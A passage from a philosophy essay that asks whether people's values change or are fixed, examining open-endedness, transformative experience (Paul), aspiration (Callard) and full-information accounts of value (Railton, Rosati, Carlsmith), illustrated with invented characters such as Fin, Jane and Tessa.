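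Even if she is right about beliefs, we still don't know what Fin values. A person can have a broad category that includes everything he will ever encounter and care about almost nothing in it. Fin may always have known that his sister might cook "something else" and still have had no attitude to meat from a tank.

### The argument from open-endedness

Ammann's favourite argument relies on this kind of novelty. People have limited minds and aren't born with a complete picture of the world, so they sometimes meet situations they have never considered and have no evaluative stance on. To get by, they have to form stances on some of these situations. Ammann holds that they can do this only through a change in values, and concludes that people's values must sometimes change.

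It is hard to deny that our minds are limited. Nobody is born with an attitude to mortgages, or even with the idea that such things could exist. It also seems impossible to go through life without forming views on some of what we come across, even if we can remain indifferent to much of it.

But a new stance may not be a new value in the relevant sense. When Fin first sees a dishwasher, he may want one because he has always hated washing up. He has formed a stance on something new, but he values the dishwasher only as a way to avoid washing up. Ammann's argument therefore requires some cases in which a person comes to value something new for its own sake.

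A greater difficulty is that someone's values can settle what she will think of a situation before she has any opinion on it. Fin's sister had never heard of meat grown in a tank either. She is a vegetarian only because she can't bear animals to suffer. When Fin explains that no animal is hurt in making it, she says she'd be happy to try some. Her answer followed from what she already cared about. Similarly, a child who has learned to add can work out 4,871 plus 2,096, a sum she has probably never met before, without changing her rule of addition.

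Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives this objection some support. She argues that we can't model growing awareness correctly unless we account for a person's dispositional attitudes towards propositions she isn't yet aware of. If people can have such attitudes, then never having thought about a proposition doesn't imply having no attitude to it.

Ammann grants that the values in question might sometimes have been latent. But she rightly points out that, because she claims only that values sometimes change, an objector would have to show that people already held every value they would ever come to hold. She adds that this would require a person's model of the world to contain, from the beginning, everything that person would ever form a view on, which is far more than a limited mind could hold. This doesn't follow, because a few general values might cover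 a great many situations, just as a child who can add has one short rule that covers every sum and doesn't need to store each answer.

A believer in fixed values can't conclude from this that every reliable response to something new reveals an old value. The wire attached to the electro-fink showed that a disposition may not exist until something tests for it. Fin's sister has an old value because her horror of animal suffering already moved her and shaped her decisions before anyone mentioned meat from a tank.

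### When existing values leave a case open

The comparison with arithmetic works because every sum has exactly one answer, but some rules leave cases unsettled. A pupil may learn that any number other than zero, raised to the power of zero, is one, and that zero raised to any positive power is zero. For zero to the power of zero, the first pattern suggests one and the second suggests zero. Mathematicians often define it as one because that is convenient, and in some settings they leave it undefined. The pupil can't find the answer just by applying what she has learned more carefully, because neither rule covers this case.

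Contraception, one of Ammann's examples, shows how this can happen to values. She points out that reliable methods freed people from limits that natural ones had imposed, and that people's attitudes to sex, marriage and the position of women changed. Suppose that in 1955 a woman named Joan disapproves of couples who sleep together before they marry. She worries that a child might be born with no father to support it, and she also feels that sex belongs in marriage. In her experience, both reasons have always supported the same judgment. In 1970 her unmarried niece tells Joan that she is on the pill and living with her boyfriend.

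If Joan objected only because she feared fatherless children, she should now stop objecting, and her values will be the same as before. If she thought sex outside marriage was wrong whether or not it could lead to a child, she should object to the niece as well, again without any change in her values. We might be able to find out which is true by asking how she used to feel about unmarried couples who couldn't have children. For example, if she avoided a sixty-year-old widow in her street because a man stayed the night there, her objection to the niece probably follows from values she already had.

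But if Joan had never come across such a case, or was shocked by the widow one week and amused by her the next, her values may have left the question open. If she spends the following summer with her niece and sees how kind the young couple are to each other, she may come to feel that kindness is what counts. If she spends it with a friend whose husband has left her for another woman, she may come to feel that sex without a promise is a kind of theft. She could know the same facts about the pill after either summer. Whichever view she reaches, she will give weight to something that had no settled weight for her before, so her values will have changed.

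Novelty therefore matters less than Ammann's argument suggests. A person's values may already settle what to do about a new invention, as with Fin's sister and the meat. They can also leave a lot unsettled about a very old situation if the person has never had to think about it. People were telling misleading truths long before Clara wondered whether doing so was honest. Ammann's argument requires that people's existing values sometimes fail to settle a question that they later answer. Meeting new things is only one way to discover this.

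A shift in a country's attitudes is poor evidence that any one person's attitudes changed, since Joan might have kept disapproving until she died and her niece might never have disapproved. The difficulty of foreseeing an invention's effects is also weak evidence that people's values change. Ammann thinks that nobody can conclusively predict how artificial wombs, if they arrive, will affect people's views about parenthood, gender and rights over one's body. As with Ruth's future views on violence, that may only show that we know too little about the values people already have.

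The argument from open-endedness gives good reason to think that values *sometimes* change, since a person's general values are very unlikely to settle every question she comes to care about. Ammann's further claim that open-endedness makes value change common needs more support. We meet new things all the time, but most are things like new soaps or biscuits, and our existing likes and dislikes are enough to deal with them.

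Fin's uncertainty about people who don't exist yet looks like a better candidate. He is kind to children, and he has planted a walnut tree that won't bear much fruit until he is old. This suggests he wants whoever comes after him to live well. It doesn't show whether he would mind if nobody came after him, and he may never have felt or done anything that shows this.

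## Transformative experience and aspiration

Suppose Fin has a daughter. A year later someone asks him whether it would matter if nobody lived after us, and he says at once that it would be dreadful. He has started reading about sea levels in 2100, and he gives money to protect a forest he will never visit. Becoming a father may have changed what he cares about, or he may have cared about future people for years and not noticed until he had a baby.

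The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences like this transformative. *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul 2019), a summary of her 2014 book, describes two ways they change a person. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if it is new to the person and teaches her what that kind of experience is like, which she could not have learned without having it. It is *personally* transformative if it changes one of her core preferences, or how she defines the kind of person she is. Strictly speaking, Paul counts an experience as transformative only if it is both.

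### Learning what something is like

The durian is a fruit that smells terrible but some people find delicious. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* mentions eating one as Paul's example of an epistemically transformative experience. Someone who has never eaten a durian can ask her friends about it, but she won't know what it tastes like until she tries it. Afterwards she can imagine eating another and decide whether she wants to. She still has the same job, loves the same people and makes her decisions on the same grounds. Even if she turns out to love durians, she may only have discovered a taste she already had, like the woman with the banana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* similarly says that tasting Vegemite or seeing colour for the first time probably transforms people only epistemically.

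Becoming a parent may transform someone in both ways. Paul thinks that Fin can't know beforehand what it is like, because the experience is bound up with the bond he will form with his child, and no description captures that. Becoming a father is also likely to change what he cares about. On her account, once Fin knows what it is like to be a father, he can accurately imagine other situations that involve fatherhood, and what he learns from imagining them can change his values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that the personal change may instead happen alongside the learning, not because of it.

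If Fin's new concern came entirely from what he learned, someone who believes in fixed values can compare him to the man who found out that his gin was petrol. On this view, Fin always wanted to protect whatever was precious, and now he has learned how precious a child is. But another father might learn the same thing from holding his daughter and go back to caring mainly about his golf. As with the two visitors to the slaughterhouse, the difference between the fathers would have to be something other than information. Fin may already have had this other quality, or he may have gained it by walking up and down with Elsie at three in the morning.

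Philosophers disagree about how much a childless person can know about what being a parent is like. According to the encyclopedia, Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has at least some evidence, and others mention babysitting or raising a cat. Paul replies that if Harman's experiences were similar enough to parenthood, she may already have known what it is like, in which case becoming a parent would not have transformed her. Kind thinks the difficulty is one of degree, and that a person with a good enough imagination could start from an afternoon's babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood.

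We don't have to settle this to decide whether parenthood changes people's values. Suppose Fin had brought up his younger brother and knew exactly what to expect. He could foresee that a child would change his priorities without yet having the new ones, like the boy who expects to lose interest in loud music. Conversely, someone who tastes durian for the first time can learn what she couldn't have imagined and keep all her values. Paul needs the claim about imagination for a different problem, which is how anyone can rationally choose an experience without knowing what it will be like or what they will want afterwards.

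### Whether parenthood reveals a preference

A transformative experience changes a core preference by definition, so calling fatherhood transformative doesn't show that it changed Fin's preferences. Paul's wording also makes it easy to confuse change with discovery. She writes that decisions about such experiences are "the path we take to discovering who we'll become", which is different from discovering who we already are. Fin might find out in March that he cares about people who will live in 2100, having only begun to care in January.

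Paul notes that parents respond differently to their new lives. Some find that the mixture of joy and difficulty doesn't suit them. For example, a man who has always loved quiet evenings may have the same preferences as before, but be disappointed to learn how few such evenings he will get. For other people, according to Paul, becoming a parent "re-forms them so that they respond by welcoming the changes". A man changed in this way used to love quiet evenings too, but now hardly misses them.

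One could say that the second man had always wanted family life more than quiet and didn't know it. To find out, we would need to know how he behaved before. If Fin used to hand babies back as soon as he politely could, found his friends' talk about their children dull, and saw nothing wrong with either reaction, there is little sign of a hidden fondness. If instead he was always the one on the floor with the children at parties, and left his brother's noisy house feeling low without knowing why, Elsie may have brought out a fondness he already had. As the example of the wire with the electro-fink showed, the fact that he would have loved a child whenever he had one isn't enough to show that the fondness was already there.

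What people say after an experience is of limited help in telling whether it changed their values or revealed them. Paul begins with a thought experiment in which Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Your friends who have accepted are delighted with their new lives, and tell you that you would have to become a vampire to understand. Paul wonders how far to trust them, since the bite may have twisted their desires. But they would be just as contented if it had shown them what they had always wanted. Parents' reports are more reliable, but their happiness is also consistent with either explanation, as are the changes that psychologists find when they question people before and after they have children.

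Fin can't have valued Elsie all along, because she didn't exist two years ago. He values her for her own sake by Kubala's test, because he would feel a loss if he exchanged her for an equally charming baby. He may always have been ready to love any child he had, but he doesn't love Elsie as a means of exercising that readiness. If his love for her counts as a new final value, people acquire one whenever they make a close friend, and value malleability is almost trivially true. Many would say that loving a particular person isn't what they mean by having values, although it satisfies Scheffler's four conditions. Even if Fin's love for Elsie is a new final value, it doesn't show whether his concern for people in 2100 is new.

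### Working to acquire a value

Fin did not set out to care about people in 2100. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) asks how a person can deliberately acquire a value she doesn't yet have. In *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, Katsafanas (2019) quotes her definition of aspiration as "the rational process by which we work to care about" something new. Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas calls this student Jane and gives her a classmate named Brad.

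Brad wants a good mark and would be fine with getting one without finding out what is good about music. Jane also wants a good mark, but she would refuse any trick that got her one without bringing her closer to loving music. She doesn't love it yet. She promises herself chocolate if she listens to a symphony a little longer, and she pinches herself to stay awake at concerts. She can't explain to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get from the class.

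It may seem impossible for Jane to give herself a new value. Callard explains why with a dilemma adapted from Galen Strawson's argument that nobody is morally responsible for anything. If Jane's love of music follows from values she already has, her old self already contained it, and she hasn't really changed. If it doesn't follow from them, she acquires it by accident or through other people's influence, so the change isn't her own doing.

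Suppose Jane used to despise classical music but comes to appreciate it because she wants to be close to her grandmother, who plays it all day. That wish can't fully explain the change, since Jane could have kept her contempt for the music and given up on being close to her grandmother. If she cared more about her grandmother, her old values determined the choice. If nothing determined it, she took up the music on a whim, and Callard thinks that Jane doesn't create her new self if it results from a whim.

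One could object that working out what one's values imply may take years and leave one a very different person. Callard accepts this but asks how Jane came to care about her grandmother. Either her caring followed from still earlier values or it came from outside her, so the same dilemma arises for a younger Jane. If we keep going back, we soon reach an infant who can't create anything.

Only half of this dilemma helps the fixed-value view. If Jane came to love music by accident, her values still changed. Strawson's argument casts doubt on whether people can change their own values, but not on whether their values change. A defender of fixed values would also have to show that no one ever gains a new final value by accident or through other people, and the dilemma gives us no reason to believe that.

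### Why endorsement and cultivation are not enough

People can approve or disapprove of their own desires. For example, Harry Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but rejects his desire for it. Callard calls such evaluation self-endorsement and argues that nobody could acquire a value through it, because we can endorse only what we already value.

Suppose Jane has exactly three values: friendship, honesty and courage. If she asks whether friendship is valuable, her love of friendship will influence her answer. She could instead ask whether someone who valued only honesty and courage should also value friendship. But if the answer is no, it has no bearing on what she should value, because she isn't that person.

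Jane could also check whether her values fit together. Perhaps she decides that she ought to value music, since she values friendship and all her friends play in orchestras. Callard points out that Jane would then have a new belief about what she ought to value, but still wouldn't value music. She would be like the daughter who is convinced that opera is a great art but stays at home. Callard adds that deciding one ought to feel something doesn't even tend to produce the feeling.

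Self-cultivation goes further, because the person acts on her conclusion. Someone who values her health joins a gym, expecting to gradually come to like exercise. Callard agrees that people do this, but thinks the old value guides the whole process, so the dilemma still applies. Joseph Raz, for instance, compares taking up a goal to making a promise. A father who has promised his son fireworks may have a duty to provide them, even if he should never have promised. Callard replies that either an earlier commitment led him to make the promise, or he made it for no reason.

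Sometimes an earlier self does have authority over a later one. A man who resolves to stop smoking is probably a better judge of whether to smoke than he will be when he craves a cigarette. Jane is in the opposite position, because she knows less about what is good in music when she starts the class than she will if she comes to love music.

Callard also discusses a banker whom Jean Hampton used as an example of a person making himself who he is. As a teenager he wanted to be a clown. His parents discouraged him, so he went to MIT, worked with computers in Silicon Valley, took an MBA and made a lot of money on Wall Street. One day he realised that he might die without having gone to clown school, so he resigned and went. Callard is struck by how little he had to learn. He needed courage to stand up to his family, but he had wanted to be a clown since his teens.

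The banker is a very good example for someone who believes that values are fixed, because his career changed twice while he kept the same wish. We know the wish was old because he had it as a teenager and his parents argued with him about it, but nobody has found comparable evidence about Jane.

### The later self as the standard

S1 is Jane at the start of the class, and S2 is the music lover she becomes. Callard says that one thing is *normatively dependent* on another if we judge the first as good or bad because of how we judge the second. Philosophers disagree, for example, about which way the dependence runs between actions and intentions. Some think an action is good because the intention behind it was good, and others think an intention is good because it belongs to the kind of character that produces good actions.

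Callard then restates the dilemma as two requirements. The continuity requirement is that either S1 or S2 depends normatively on the other, so that the change isn't random. The novelty requirement is that S2 has at least one value that doesn't depend on the values of S1. These requirements contradict each other only if S2 has to depend on S1, and she proposes that S1 depends on S2 instead. Jane at the start of the class tries to live up to the later Jane rather than deciding what the later Jane should be like. Her efforts succeed or fail by the later Jane's standards.

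Callard rightly denies that this means the future causes the past. Jane's present desires cause her to sign up, and the promise of chocolate may cause her to sit through the slow movement. The later Jane only provides the standard for judging whether these were steps in the right direction.

Callard calls the reasons on which Jane acts *proleptic*, or roughly "anticipatory". A proleptic reason has two faces. The proximate face is what appeals to Jane as she is now, such as the chocolate and the good mark. The distal face is the value of music, which only the later Jane will fully understand. Callard insists that the two faces belong to a single reason. If Jane said she was listening because music is worth listening to, she would be claiming to love it more than she does. If she mentioned only her mark, she would sound like Brad. If she acted on both as separate reasons, she would already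 be a music lover, and it would be odd for her to take a class in how to appreciate music.

People who want an entertaining evening and settle on a curry and a game of cards are filling in a vague goal. Even before they choose a plan, they know why they are finishing their work in the afternoon, because they will enjoy any sort of evening more if their work is done. Jane isn't merely filling in a vague goal. Callard says that even her purchase of a bus pass to get to class is uncertain, because she doesn't really know why she is taking the class.

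But suppose Jane falls ill in the fifth week and never hears music again. No later Jane will love music, so Callard's proposal, taken literally, provides no standard for judging the five weeks. Yet Jane was surely making progress if she could follow a theme that she would have missed in the first week. Callard can answer that the standard comes from the person Jane was trying to become, whether or not that person ever exists. This seems sensible, but it makes the standard an idea of what it is to appreciate music, which plenty of people other than Jane already fit.

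Callard considers a related objection, that Jane is guided by the value of music and not by her future self. She replies that Jane's pinching herself is a sign of *not* appreciating music, and that we can see it as a response to the value of music only because it is a step towards listening without pinching. So we have to mention full appreciation to make sense of what Jane does. That is probably true, but the appreciation could be her teacher's rather than her own.

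Katsafanas notices that Callard's aspirants all have people to copy, and that she doesn't seem to discuss anyone who aspires to appreciate something that nobody else values. For example, a man might suspect that there is something beautiful in the hum of electricity substations and spend his weekends trying to hear it. He has no teacher, so his later self may be the only judge of his progress. Callard's proposal would matter most in his case, but it would also be hardest to trust, because he might have talked himself into finding the hum beautiful.

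Jane could also talk herself into believing that she likes the music. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, describes someone who wants to like yoga and can't tell whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself that she does. Her friends may be unable to tell either. Thomason agrees with Callard that trying differs from pretending, but doubts that we can easily tell which one a person is doing, especially near the beginning. It may become clearer over time. If Jane still puts on a string quartet when she is alone, she probably isn't pretending.

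### Whether aspirants need a special kind of reason

Katsafanas accepts that people work to acquire new values, but doubts that this raises any special puzzle. He used to hate running, and wanted to stop at every moment of a run. But he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge, and he wanted to enjoy the running itself, so he kept at it. Running became easier, which removed one of his reasons against it. He also began to notice things he hadn't expected to like, such as being able to hold himself to a course in spite of the pain. Eventually he loved running for its own sake.

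At every stage he had ordinary reasons to run, and they changed as he did. Katsafanas thinks the same is true of Jane. He adds that it is not unusual for considerations to combine without simply adding up. A good athlete wants opponents who might beat him, and he also wants to win. He could put stones in his socks if he wanted only difficulty, or play against children if he wanted only to win. His reason to look for strong opponents is intelligible, and we don't need to give it two faces. It is also not unusual to have an incomplete grasp of one's goals. People often argue with a friend intentionally without knowing all their motives.

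Callard replies that if we explain each evening's listening by that evening's chocolate, the evenings may add up to a love of music, but we leave out that Jane was aiming at it, so she seems to differ from Brad only in luck. This objection is fair against an account that mentions only chocolate. It is weaker against Katsafanas, because he includes his wish to enjoy running among his ordinary desires. Jane can likewise want to love music, and that wish explains why she turns down the tricks that Brad would accept.

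Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, makes a similar objection in more detail by describing Jane in two other ways. In one, she is simply interested in music. Perhaps a piece once absorbed her, or baffled and intrigued her, and she then read a critic who had evidently heard more in it than she had. She takes the class to find out what she is missing. If asked why, she can say that she likes music but can tell there is more in it to like. This answer is complete and honest, and it refers only to what she already knows and feels.

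The other description is closer to Callard's. Here Jane gets almost no pleasure from music and resorts to chocolate and pinching. Wolfson thinks this Jane mostly feels guilty about not appreciating something she believes to be good. Her desire for music may be weak, but her strong dissatisfaction with herself explains why she stays in the class. Neither description has her acting on a reason that she will have only later.

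Callard describes two women, Anne and Sue, who enjoy music equally. Sue is content with that, while Anne aspires to appreciate music more, so only Anne has a reason to take a music class. Callard thinks Anne's present desire for music can't explain this, because a desire to listen explains why someone listens, not why she tries to strengthen that desire. Wolfson answers that Anne is dissatisfied and Sue isn't, and that dissatisfaction is an ordinary motive.

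Callard could still say that Anne's dissatisfaction is directed at something she can't describe, since she thinks her idea of music is inadequate but can't yet say what an adequate one would include. Wolfson would accept that, but he points out that hoping to get more out of a class than one can foresee is a reason one has now. I think he is right and we can explain what Jane does without proleptic reasons. We may still need to mention full appreciation to say whether she has succeeded.

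The original dilemma then looks like a false one, for a simpler reason than Callard gives. She herself says that people often have an inkling of a value they don't fully grasp. An inkling can make Jane's efforts reasonable without implying everything she will later love. So her love of music needn't be either a logical consequence of her old values or an accident. Usually the inkling comes from outside. In one of Callard's examples, a man happens to be in Osaka and eats extraordinarily well. He didn't plan to be struck by the food, but he then spent years tasting and cooking.

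### Old reasons for a new value

Callard might classify Katsafanas's running as self-cultivation, because he began it for the sake of things he already cared about. If so, the dilemma implies that his old self already contained his love of running, but it didn't. He hated every minute at first, and would have been glad to get the fresh air and the clear head some other way, but he came to love the running itself. His old values gave him reasons to acquire the new one without already including it.

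The dilemma seems convincing partly because its first half treats these as the same. The woman who joins the gym may value exercise for years only as a means to health. But if she comes to love it for its own sake, as Garry came to love poetry, she has gained a final value through a process that her concern for health started and made reasonable. Wolfson similarly observes that someone who goes to medical school for a steady income, which Callard doesn't count as aspiration, may also come out with new values.

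Callard wants to explain how people can make themselves into someone new, and she may have good reasons for setting these cases aside. But these cases matter as much as Jane's for understanding value malleability.

Philosophers often compare a developing person to a boat that its sailors have to rebuild at sea, because we can't step outside our own values to repair them. Callard uses this image, which fits both Jane and the woman at the gym. It allows more than the patching it seems to imply, because it requires only that the people on board do the work. They could turn a rowing boat into a warship with three banks of oars, one plank at a time, without going ashore.

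### Discovering music and coming to love it

Callard describes aspiration as learning about value. If Jane succeeds, she will hear things in a late Beethoven quartet that she used to miss. She will also look forward to it, mind when the viola is out of tune, and keep an evening free for it, none of which she did before. So a successful aspirant discovers something valuable in the world, and her own values change. They would have changed even if music had no real value to discover.

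Looking back, Jane may say that loving music was what she was after all along, as Callard expects aspirants to say. This needn't mean that she loved music latently from the start. She could have wanted to love music for years without yet loving it, just as someone can want to speak Portuguese without yet speaking it, and still have recognised that love when she found it.

Jane's inkling complicates this. The more we accept Wolfson's description, in which she is already curious and gets some pleasure from listening, the more she seems to value music a little from the beginning. On that reading, a weak value grows strong. This is still a considerable change in what she values if she used to give up music for any film her friends wanted to see and now plans her holidays around it.

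Wolfson also suspects that there are far fewer distinct values than Callard seems to imply. If he is right, that would help the fixed-value view more than his previous doubt does. Only people who know gymnastics can see what is thrilling about an excellent pommel horse routine, but what they see is grace, strength and precision, which people admired long before anyone invented the pommel horse. Perhaps Jane always valued order and surprise, and has learned to find them in quartets.

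This may be true of some people. If Jane would happily give up quartets for chess problems that offered as much order and surprise, she has found a new way to enjoy something she already valued. But if she would miss the quartets however good the chess was, she has come to care about them as well. Two values can share an element and still be different. Nearly everyone who loves dogs values loyalty, but a man who has valued loyalty all his life may still have begun to love dogs at fifty.

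Callard also thinks that people can aspire only to something good. In her view, a young man who works at becoming a gangster is ambitious for money or power, and there is no further value for him to discover. Thomason worries that this makes the account too moralistic. Her example is Lemmy Kilmister, who wanted his band Motörhead to be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world. It isn't obvious what is good about that, but the band could clearly work towards it by playing louder and faster. Even if aspiration is limited to good things, value malleability is not. The young man's values have changed for the worse if he used to feel sick at the sight of a beating and has trained himself to admire one.

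Thomason also suspects that philosophers, who tend to plan their lives carefully, tend to overestimate how many people change in the way Callard describes. Her example is a woman who gets up early to exercise because she has no other time for it. The woman starts waking early on other days too, finds that she is in a good mood, and begins going into the office before everyone else. She is surprised when a colleague calls her a morning person, because she never set out to be one. She may only like getting more work done. But if she has come to love the early morning for its own sake, she has gained a final value without aspiring to it, and there are probably many more people like her than like Jane.

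## Whether reflection reveals values or makes them

Unlike the woman who came to love early mornings, who never asked herself what she valued, Tessa thinks about little else for a month. She designs bridges for a firm in London, and the small port where she grew up has offered her a job looking after its harbour wall. Taking it would end her career as a bridge designer. She has until the end of March to reply, and at first she can't say whether she cares more about her career or the town. She spends a weekend there and argues with her brother. Just before the deadline, she concludes that the town matters more to her and accepts the job.

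Did she find out which of the two she already valued more, or did a month of thinking make the town matter more? She will probably say that she "realised" it, but people who have just talked themselves into a new priority say that too. What she was like in February is better evidence. If she had subscribed to the port's weekly paper for twenty years, and once turned down a promotion because it would have meant living in Singapore, she probably found an answer that was already there. If she had missed family birthdays for deadlines about as often as she had done the reverse, and regretted both equally, the month of thinking probably made the town matter more.

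Someone who believes values are fixed can say that there was an answer even in the second case, the answer Tessa would give if she knew everything relevant and thought it through properly.

### The values a person would have if fully informed

Loeb (1995) imagines wanting to see a certain man hanged, then losing the desire when he learns that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. He would also be less keen to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In both cases the later desire seems better, apparently because he knows more. If a little information improves our desires, we might expect complete information to improve them as far as possible. Idealised values are the values an agent would have with full information and after careful reflection.

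In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew, he would want himself to drink something clear instead. In Railton's general formula, which Loeb quotes, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation while fully and vividly informed about it and about himself. The informed self acts as an adviser. A Tessa who knew everything would not need a map of the harbour, but she would want the actual Tessa to have one.

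This explains how a fixed fact can lie behind changing opinions. On 5 March Tessa thinks her career matters more, on 12 March she has no idea, and on 30 March she thinks the town does. If full information and reflection would always lead her to the town, then that was true on all three dates, and her opinions were better or worse guesses about it. Similarly, people lifting a suitcase may guess that it weighs 18 or 25 kilos, but even before anyone weighs it, it is true that the airport scales would show 23. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, says that on Railton's account such facts are natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, though he doubts that the account can achieve everything it is meant to. Lewis (1989) defends a related "dispositional theory of value", on which, very roughly, something is a value for us if we would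 be disposed to value it once we had imagined it as fully as we could.

These are theories of what is good or valuable, not of what Tessa values. Railton himself separates what an individual values from what meets a standard of evaluation that he recognises. He also says we wouldn't believe someone who claimed to value honesty but never showed the slightest urge to act honestly when it was easy. To get from these theories to fixed values, we also need to claim that a person's *real* values are her idealised ones.

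That claim is implausible if it covers everything. A fully informed Tessa might be passionate about beetles. Perhaps beetles would be good for the actual Tessa, but she has never thought about them, so it would be odd to say she values them. Even Lonnie, as he learns to drink clear liquids when he is ill, eventually comes to want them for their own sake. The claim is more plausible about the town and the career, because Tessa already values both and we are asking only how much weight each has.

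If reflection makes values, it is also puzzling why full information should matter. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes an argument by the philosopher David Enoch about a watch. We have reason to keep its battery charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, so a watch with a flat battery may be wrong. If the watch *made* it noon by pointing to twelve, any reading would be right, and the battery wouldn't matter. If Tessa takes care to be rested and well informed because she might otherwise get the answer wrong, she likewise seems to assume that the answer doesn't depend on her reflection. Someone who says that Tessa's values just are whatever she would conclude under good conditions has to give another reason for choosing those conditions.

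One such reason is to avoid mistakes about means. If Tessa wants to live in the port to be near an old friend, she had better find out that the friend has moved to Leeds. But she could know where everybody lives and still not know how much the town matters to her.

### Different routes through the same facts

Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that much of the difficulty comes from how people's minds work. He imagines a robot called Clippy with an instruction to maximise paperclips written in one place in its machinery. We could make Clippy better informed and more intelligent, and check each time that the instruction hadn't changed. People don't store their values in one place like this, and their beliefs, desires and habits of thought are too mixed together for us to give someone a great deal of new information while keeping her values fixed. And if we define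 her values as whatever a procedure ends up producing, we can't object to the procedure because it changed them.

Two reasonable procedures might then lead Tessa to different answers. Suppose she visits the port first, on the first weekend of March. She walks along the harbour wall with her father, who shows her where the sea came over in January, and three people stop to ask when she is moving back. When she visits the site of her new bridge a fortnight later, she finds it impressive but keeps thinking that she will never meet anyone who crosses it. Now suppose she visits the bridge first. She watches the last section drop into place, and the welders cheer. At the port a fortnight later, the wall looks small, and the three people who ask when she is moving back don't seem to consider that she already has a job.

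Ines could visit either the island or the guesthouse first. Either way, by the end of March she has seen both places and learned the same facts, but she could end up with different values depending on the order. Carlsmith thinks this may happen even to people with full information, because what someone learns early can change how they respond to what they learn later.

We could tell Tessa to keep going until the order no longer makes a difference. Perhaps after a year she would always choose the town. But Carlsmith doubts that information alone would bring this about. On the view he takes from Hume, we can learn from facts how to get what we want, but not what to want for its own sake. If Tessa can't learn from a few facts how to weigh two things she values for their own sake, it is hard to see how she could learn it from all the facts. She would still have to decide how far to trust the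 lift she feels when the train reaches the coast and her belief that people shouldn't waste a long training. Philosophers recommend balancing such feelings against such principles, but there is more than one way to do this.

Tessa's own opinions about how to reflect might favor a single procedure. For example, she may trust decisions she makes when she is rested and has talked to her brother. Carlsmith raises several problems with relying on these opinions. She may be as torn about how to decide as about what to choose, trusting her calm judgement on some days and her first reaction on others. It is also unclear why her views about how to reflect should have authority over everything else she cares about. If a procedure she approves of led her to give up her parents, she could reasonably conclude that she had been wrong to approve of it.

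Choosing the procedure that she would approve of after reflecting well is circular, because we don't yet know what counts as reflecting well. Her approval after going through a procedure isn't enough either, since a brainwasher could make his victims approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith describes an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. He thinks of the novel as a kind of brainwashing, even though he would think it had opened his eyes if he read it.

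It is also hard to say when reflection is complete. Carlsmith considers defining his values as what ten copies of himself would want after thinking for a thousand years, then wonders why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. Tessa thought for a month because the harbour authority wanted an answer by the thirty-first. If she would have chosen London after two months and the town again after three, we have no obvious reason to treat any of these choices as the answer she was looking for.

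### An adviser too unlike the person she advises

If Tessa had full information, she would know what it is like to be a trawlerman, a nun and a cabinet minister, and to live every life open to her. She would need a far larger mind than she has now. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which it can describe only as something like happiness. Carlsmith would want that world if he became this being, but now he would rather have a field of happy puppies. He doesn't know whether the being has understood what he really values or has turned into something else.

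*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* explains why it is worrying to idealise a person too far. People are attracted to desire-based accounts because they think the standard for judging someone's life shouldn't be completely alien to her own ends. Too much idealisation may bring back an alien standard and present it as hers.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls the fully informed self an "Ideal Advisor". One of her two objections to it, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review, is that a person may not care what her advisor wants for her. A man who hates chocolate, for example, needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of him loves it. The same problem arises for a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to know how this feels to them, and may therefore want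 her to stop. But if the woman has no empathy herself, the advisor's wish may not move her.

Sarch (2010) rejects the requirement behind this objection, which is that something can be good for a person in itself only if she is capable of caring about it. He argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for the requirement succeeds. He may be right about what is good for people, since a hermit might be better off with friends he could never want. But it would be very strange to say that the hermit *values* friendship, so Sarch's reply doesn't help someone who wants to use idealised values to show that a person's values were there all along.

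Beaulieu's reply in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* does help. He counts a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. Suppose Tessa finds her old neighbours tedious but wishes she were someone who had time for them. An adviser who wants her to be patient with them then appeals to something that already motivates her, even if she is seldom patient. The reply works only when the person already has the ideal, and the woman who points out her friends' faults may have no wish to be kinder.

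Rosati's other objection is that the adviser is impossible. Someone who compares liquorice ice cream with peach keeps the same tastes while she tries both. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness also means choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate each life fully, the adviser would have to be the kind of person who lives it. Norlin says she would be so like a chameleon that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Tessa's two lives are less extreme, but after ten years at the port she would probably enjoy slow conversations that now make her look at her watch.

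Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also concludes that the approach is unworkable. According to the summary in *Against utilitarianism*, he considers an adviser who learns about possible lives by living them. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, she will come to the quiet port after a dozen lives in great cities, and she won't experience it as someone who has seldom left it does. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she can experience each one properly, but her verdicts may conflict, and she will need some way to combine them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel as saying that the limitations we remove when we idealise a person play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Tessa's love of the port may depend partly on her having only one home town.

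None of this proves that an adviser is impossible. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that imagining one leads to vexing problems. Gwern observes in *Against utilitarianism* that Sobel's argument depends on an adviser who never errs, and that hardly any moral theory could meet that standard. The post also cites a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who says a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise.

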